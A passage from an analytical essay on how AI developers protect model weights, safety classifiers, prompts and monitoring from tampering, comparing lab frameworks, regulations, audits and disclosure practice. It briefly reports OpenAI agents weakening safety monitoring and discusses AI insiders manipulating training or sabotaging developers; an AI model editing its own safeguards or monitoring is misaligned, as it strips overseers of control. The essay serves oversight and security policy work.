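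Defenders of the cloud companies pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which are designed to give operators no access to customers' data and had been examined by an outside security firm. This is good evidence that remote administrators can't reach the data, but weaker evidence that the data is safe from someone who can open the machine. The interposer attacks of 2025 showed that physical access could defeat the protections on other hardware.

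### Anthropic's goals for 2027

Anthropic now publishes goals with target dates in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The security section covers "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. This scope is broader than the ASL-3 standard's, but the goals are less binding. Anthropic says the goals may change, though it will try not to weaken them just because it can't meet them.

Anthropic's goal closest to this subject is to have, by January 1, 2027, central records of all its critical AI development activities and AI systems that search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. One reason it gives is to make sure that nobody, including its own models, has manipulated training.

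Such records could connect events that look harmless separately, such as a change to the code that reads a prompt and a different engineer's edit to that prompt a week later. How much they help with deployed safeguards depends on what Anthropic counts as development, which might not include a new exemption for a customer. The records would also need protection from the insiders whose actions they document.

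A second goal, due by July 1, 2027, is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements that would harden internal systems against attacks on weights and training. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded this goal to cover the physical security of data centres and the security of the platforms that run its models, because it is building more of its own facilities. Outsiders can't see the full list, so they will have to take the company's word on whether it has met the goal.

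Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the hardening might finish months later.

In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows researchers down and had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production, but it had done little on the corresponding physical security.

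### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the broadest written promise about changes. For models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI says it will require staff to authorize, document, test and approve all modifications to systems, applications and infrastructure before deployment. Changes to critical infrastructure should have approval from several people, and engineers should be able to restore earlier versions. A classifier's threshold is surely part of a system, so the promise ought to cover it. Changing the threshold would also need a second approver if OpenAI counts it as critical infrastructure, a term the framework doesn't define.

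OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes current practice and also serves as the company's compliance document for California and the EU. In it, OpenAI promises to maintain the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of critical assets. The assets it names are weights, training data and customer data, but not prompts, classifiers or exemption lists. For weights it lists encryption, logging and multi-party approval of access, and for insiders it lists screening, training and monitoring for unusual activity.

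When OpenAI's agents weakened its safety monitoring, the approval rule either didn't cover the monitoring settings or didn't stop an agent with an employee's permissions. OpenAI has not published enough to tell which.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. For its Astra model, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tighter network access and stronger encryption of weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported. These measures mostly guard against harm by the model and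 theft of its weights. The monitoring might also catch an agent editing a safeguard, provided the agent can't edit the monitoring first.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets security levels for models according to what the models can do, and presents these levels as protection against the theft of weights. Google's check on Borg does restrict changes to deployed software and settings, with the exceptions described earlier.

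Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 promises to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and theft, as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta has published the weights of many other models, and anyone who downloads them can alter their own copy. Meta can sign the original weights but can't control what other companies serve.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 likewise concentrates on theft, by motivated attackers who don't work for a state. Yet xAI seems to be the only one of the five to have promised publicly, after the edits to Grok, that employees can't change a system prompt without review. No outsider has confirmed that it kept the promise.

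| Developer | Theft of weights | Tampering with weights | Changes to prompts, classifiers and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commitment, with many insiders excluded | Goal for 2027 | Reported practice for some code repositories |
| OpenAI | Reported practice | General commitment to integrity | General commitment to approve all changes |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels | Not addressed in its safety framework | Reported practice for many services, with exceptions |
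| Meta | Commitment for the most dangerous models | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| xAI | Reported practice against non-state thieves | Not addressed | Commitment for prompts only |

A blank in such a table may mean only that a company doesn't publish its controls, but customers can't hold it to controls it hasn't disclosed.

### What outside rules require

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional criminals who attack opportunistically. Level 3 adds organized crime and insiders, level 4 adds the ordinary operations of leading states, and level 5 adds their highest-priority operations. Google DeepMind's framework refers to these levels. The scale measures resistance to theft, so a company could reach level 3 and still let one employee raise a classifier's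 threshold. RAND's 2026 guide also concentrates on theft.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they meet the EU AI Act. Its security chapter covers unauthorized access, unauthorized release and theft. It addresses insiders, including AI models that might sabotage their developer, and calls for background checks on people who can read or write unreleased weights. It also asks companies to check training data for tampering. It has no comparable measure for the threshold or exemption list of a running service.

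Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign, though the AI Act still applies to it. Signatories send their full safety framework to the EU's AI Office, while the public may get only a summary. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. Regulators could therefore look for tampering controls, but the code contains no instruction to check whether live settings match approved ones.

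California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more explicit about integrity. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties. This covers tampering, including by insiders, but only for weights. Developers must also report certain critical incidents to the state. Unauthorized modification of weights counts as one if it results in death or injury, so a company that found a swapped model before anyone was hurt might not have to report it under that heading.

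SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The threat of a fine gives developers some reason to keep their published promises, but it also encourages them to write vague ones, because a violation of "two people approve every change to a classifier" is much easier to prove than a violation of "we maintain integrity." The law doesn't require routine outside audits.

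Government guidance, which is not binding, comes closest to covering the whole safety configuration. The US standards agency NIST advises developers in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) to protect weights and configuration parameters from unauthorized modification, and to provide digests or signatures for models. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency published with other American and allied agencies the same year, recommends keeping models, parameters and configurations under version control and using signatures to check their origin and integrity.

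| Rule or guidance | Covers tampering? | Covers insiders? | Covers deployed settings? | Who checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels | Little: it measures theft | Yes, from level 3 | No | Nobody |
| EU code | Partly: write access and training data | Yes | Not specifically | The AI Office can |
| SB 53 | Yes, for weights | Yes | No | The attorney general can sue |
| NIST guidance | Yes | Through access controls | Yes, as configuration parameters | Nobody |
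| Allied guidance | Yes | Through access controls | Yes, as configurations | Nobody |

The documents that describe the right controls are voluntary, and the binding ones omit most safety settings. A regulator could cover more of those settings with little effort by replacing "model weights" in the binding documents with a longer list of files.

### What an outside reviewer can see

Some companies already pay for outside audits. OpenAI reports regular SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accounting firm tests over several months whether a company follows its own security controls. Auditors typically pick a sample of changes and ask for evidence that someone approved each one. That could be a useful check on threshold edits, but the company defines which systems the audit covers and normally shows the full report only to customers under a confidentiality agreement. In *Preparing our next security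 sprint to harden OpenAI*, OpenAI said in November 2026 that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would help test its defences. Such testing can find ways to change a setting, but it is less suited to detecting whether someone has already changed one.

In March 2026, the evaluation organization METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR had access to the unredacted version and also judged whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

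Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their access unusually clearly in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published that October. They had worked solely from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. They could test whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence, but could not inspect a server to see whether that evidence was true. A reviewer working this way could not have seen an omission that Anthropic itself hadn't noticed, such as the missing classifiers on its feedback platforms in February.

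Access has since improved. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. The company can still require the team to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

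METR released its first results under deeper access on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish that disagreement. But for the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

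These studies concern how models behave and how much they speed up research. A team with the same access could also audit the safety configuration. It could choose 100 servers at random, compare the thresholds, prompts and exemptions in memory with the signed release, and then ask an engineer to try to change a prompt without anyone else's involvement. A result such as "99 of 100 servers matched" would reveal no trade secrets. The team should collect the values itself or check attestation reports, because a company dashboard might display the approved threshold even if the servers were using a different one.

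Reviewers in an earlier pilot acknowledged that their methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. Unannounced inspections would help, and so would having someone other than management choose the reviewers. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, has had the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewer.

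### How much to disclose

Outsiders know about Anthropic's eleven months of unfiltered contractor traffic because the company disclosed it in its August report. The Next Web considered it the most serious matter in the report. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, changed his mind partly because this one contained alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to reveal. The disclosure also lets other developers look for the same fault in their own services. Publishing a control helps outsiders notice when it is missing, and nobody could have debated the insider footnote if Anthropic had kept its policy private.

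Publishing details such as a list of unmonitored routes would help attackers, so Anthropic was right to withhold the simple ways of disabling its internal monitoring until it has fixed them. Secrecy protects less against insiders. Anthropic gives its full roadmap to every full-time employee, so the redactions hide current weaknesses from outsiders but not from the people with the easiest access.

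Companies also redact for commercial reasons. Anthropic told METR that its cuts to the November study removed information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, since faster competitors could increase the danger, but it is separate from the concern that published details could help intruders. SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and requires them to describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow.

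Cryptographers have long designed systems to remain secure when the enemy knows everything except the key. Approval rules can meet the same standard. Disclosing that every threshold change needs two people's approval gives customers useful information and helps an attacker little. A company could also safely publish which artifacts its signatures cover, how many exemptions are active and how long staff took to notice the last fault planted as a test. It could tell a reviewer where an unfixed gap is and publish the location after the repair.

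### When the customer distrusts the vendor

All these arrangements treat the vendor as the one entitled to make changes, but some customers see the vendor as the threat. In 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals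 court to rehear the September case.

A vendor that can change a model at any time could make it refuse certain tasks, or do them badly, without the customer's consent. One technical safeguard is to have the customer's servers load a release only if both the vendor and the customer have signed its manifest. If the vendor delivered release 43, release 42 would keep running until the customer had tested the new release on its own work and signed it. Attestation could then confirm that the servers had loaded only releases with both signatures.

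This works only on servers reserved for that customer, and it protects against later changes, not against flaws already in the weights, such as a backdoor. A signature also doesn't oblige the vendor to supply the next model. If the manifest has an expiry date, the vendor could shut the service down by declining to renew it, so a distrustful customer would want the right to extend the date without the vendor.

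Requiring the customer to sign each change makes the service less safe when the vendor has an urgent fix. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new jailbreak cuts the share of harmful requests a classifier catches from 93% to 50%, and that 100 such requests arrive each day. If the customer takes two weeks to test and sign the repaired classifier, the service answers about 600 harmful requests that the repair would have blocked. The number would probably be far lower on a government network with vetted users, but it could be higher on a large public commercial service.

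The rule suggested earlier for on-call staff would work for most customers: the vendor could tighten a safeguard without prior approval, and the customer would confirm the change within a few days. A military customer may object because it fears that the vendor could make the model suddenly refuse more requests during an operation. It could instead approve a stricter release in advance and control when to switch to it, with a duty to decide within hours of a warning. The vendor would then have to accept that the customer might decide wrongly, and the contract should specify who is responsible for any resulting harm.
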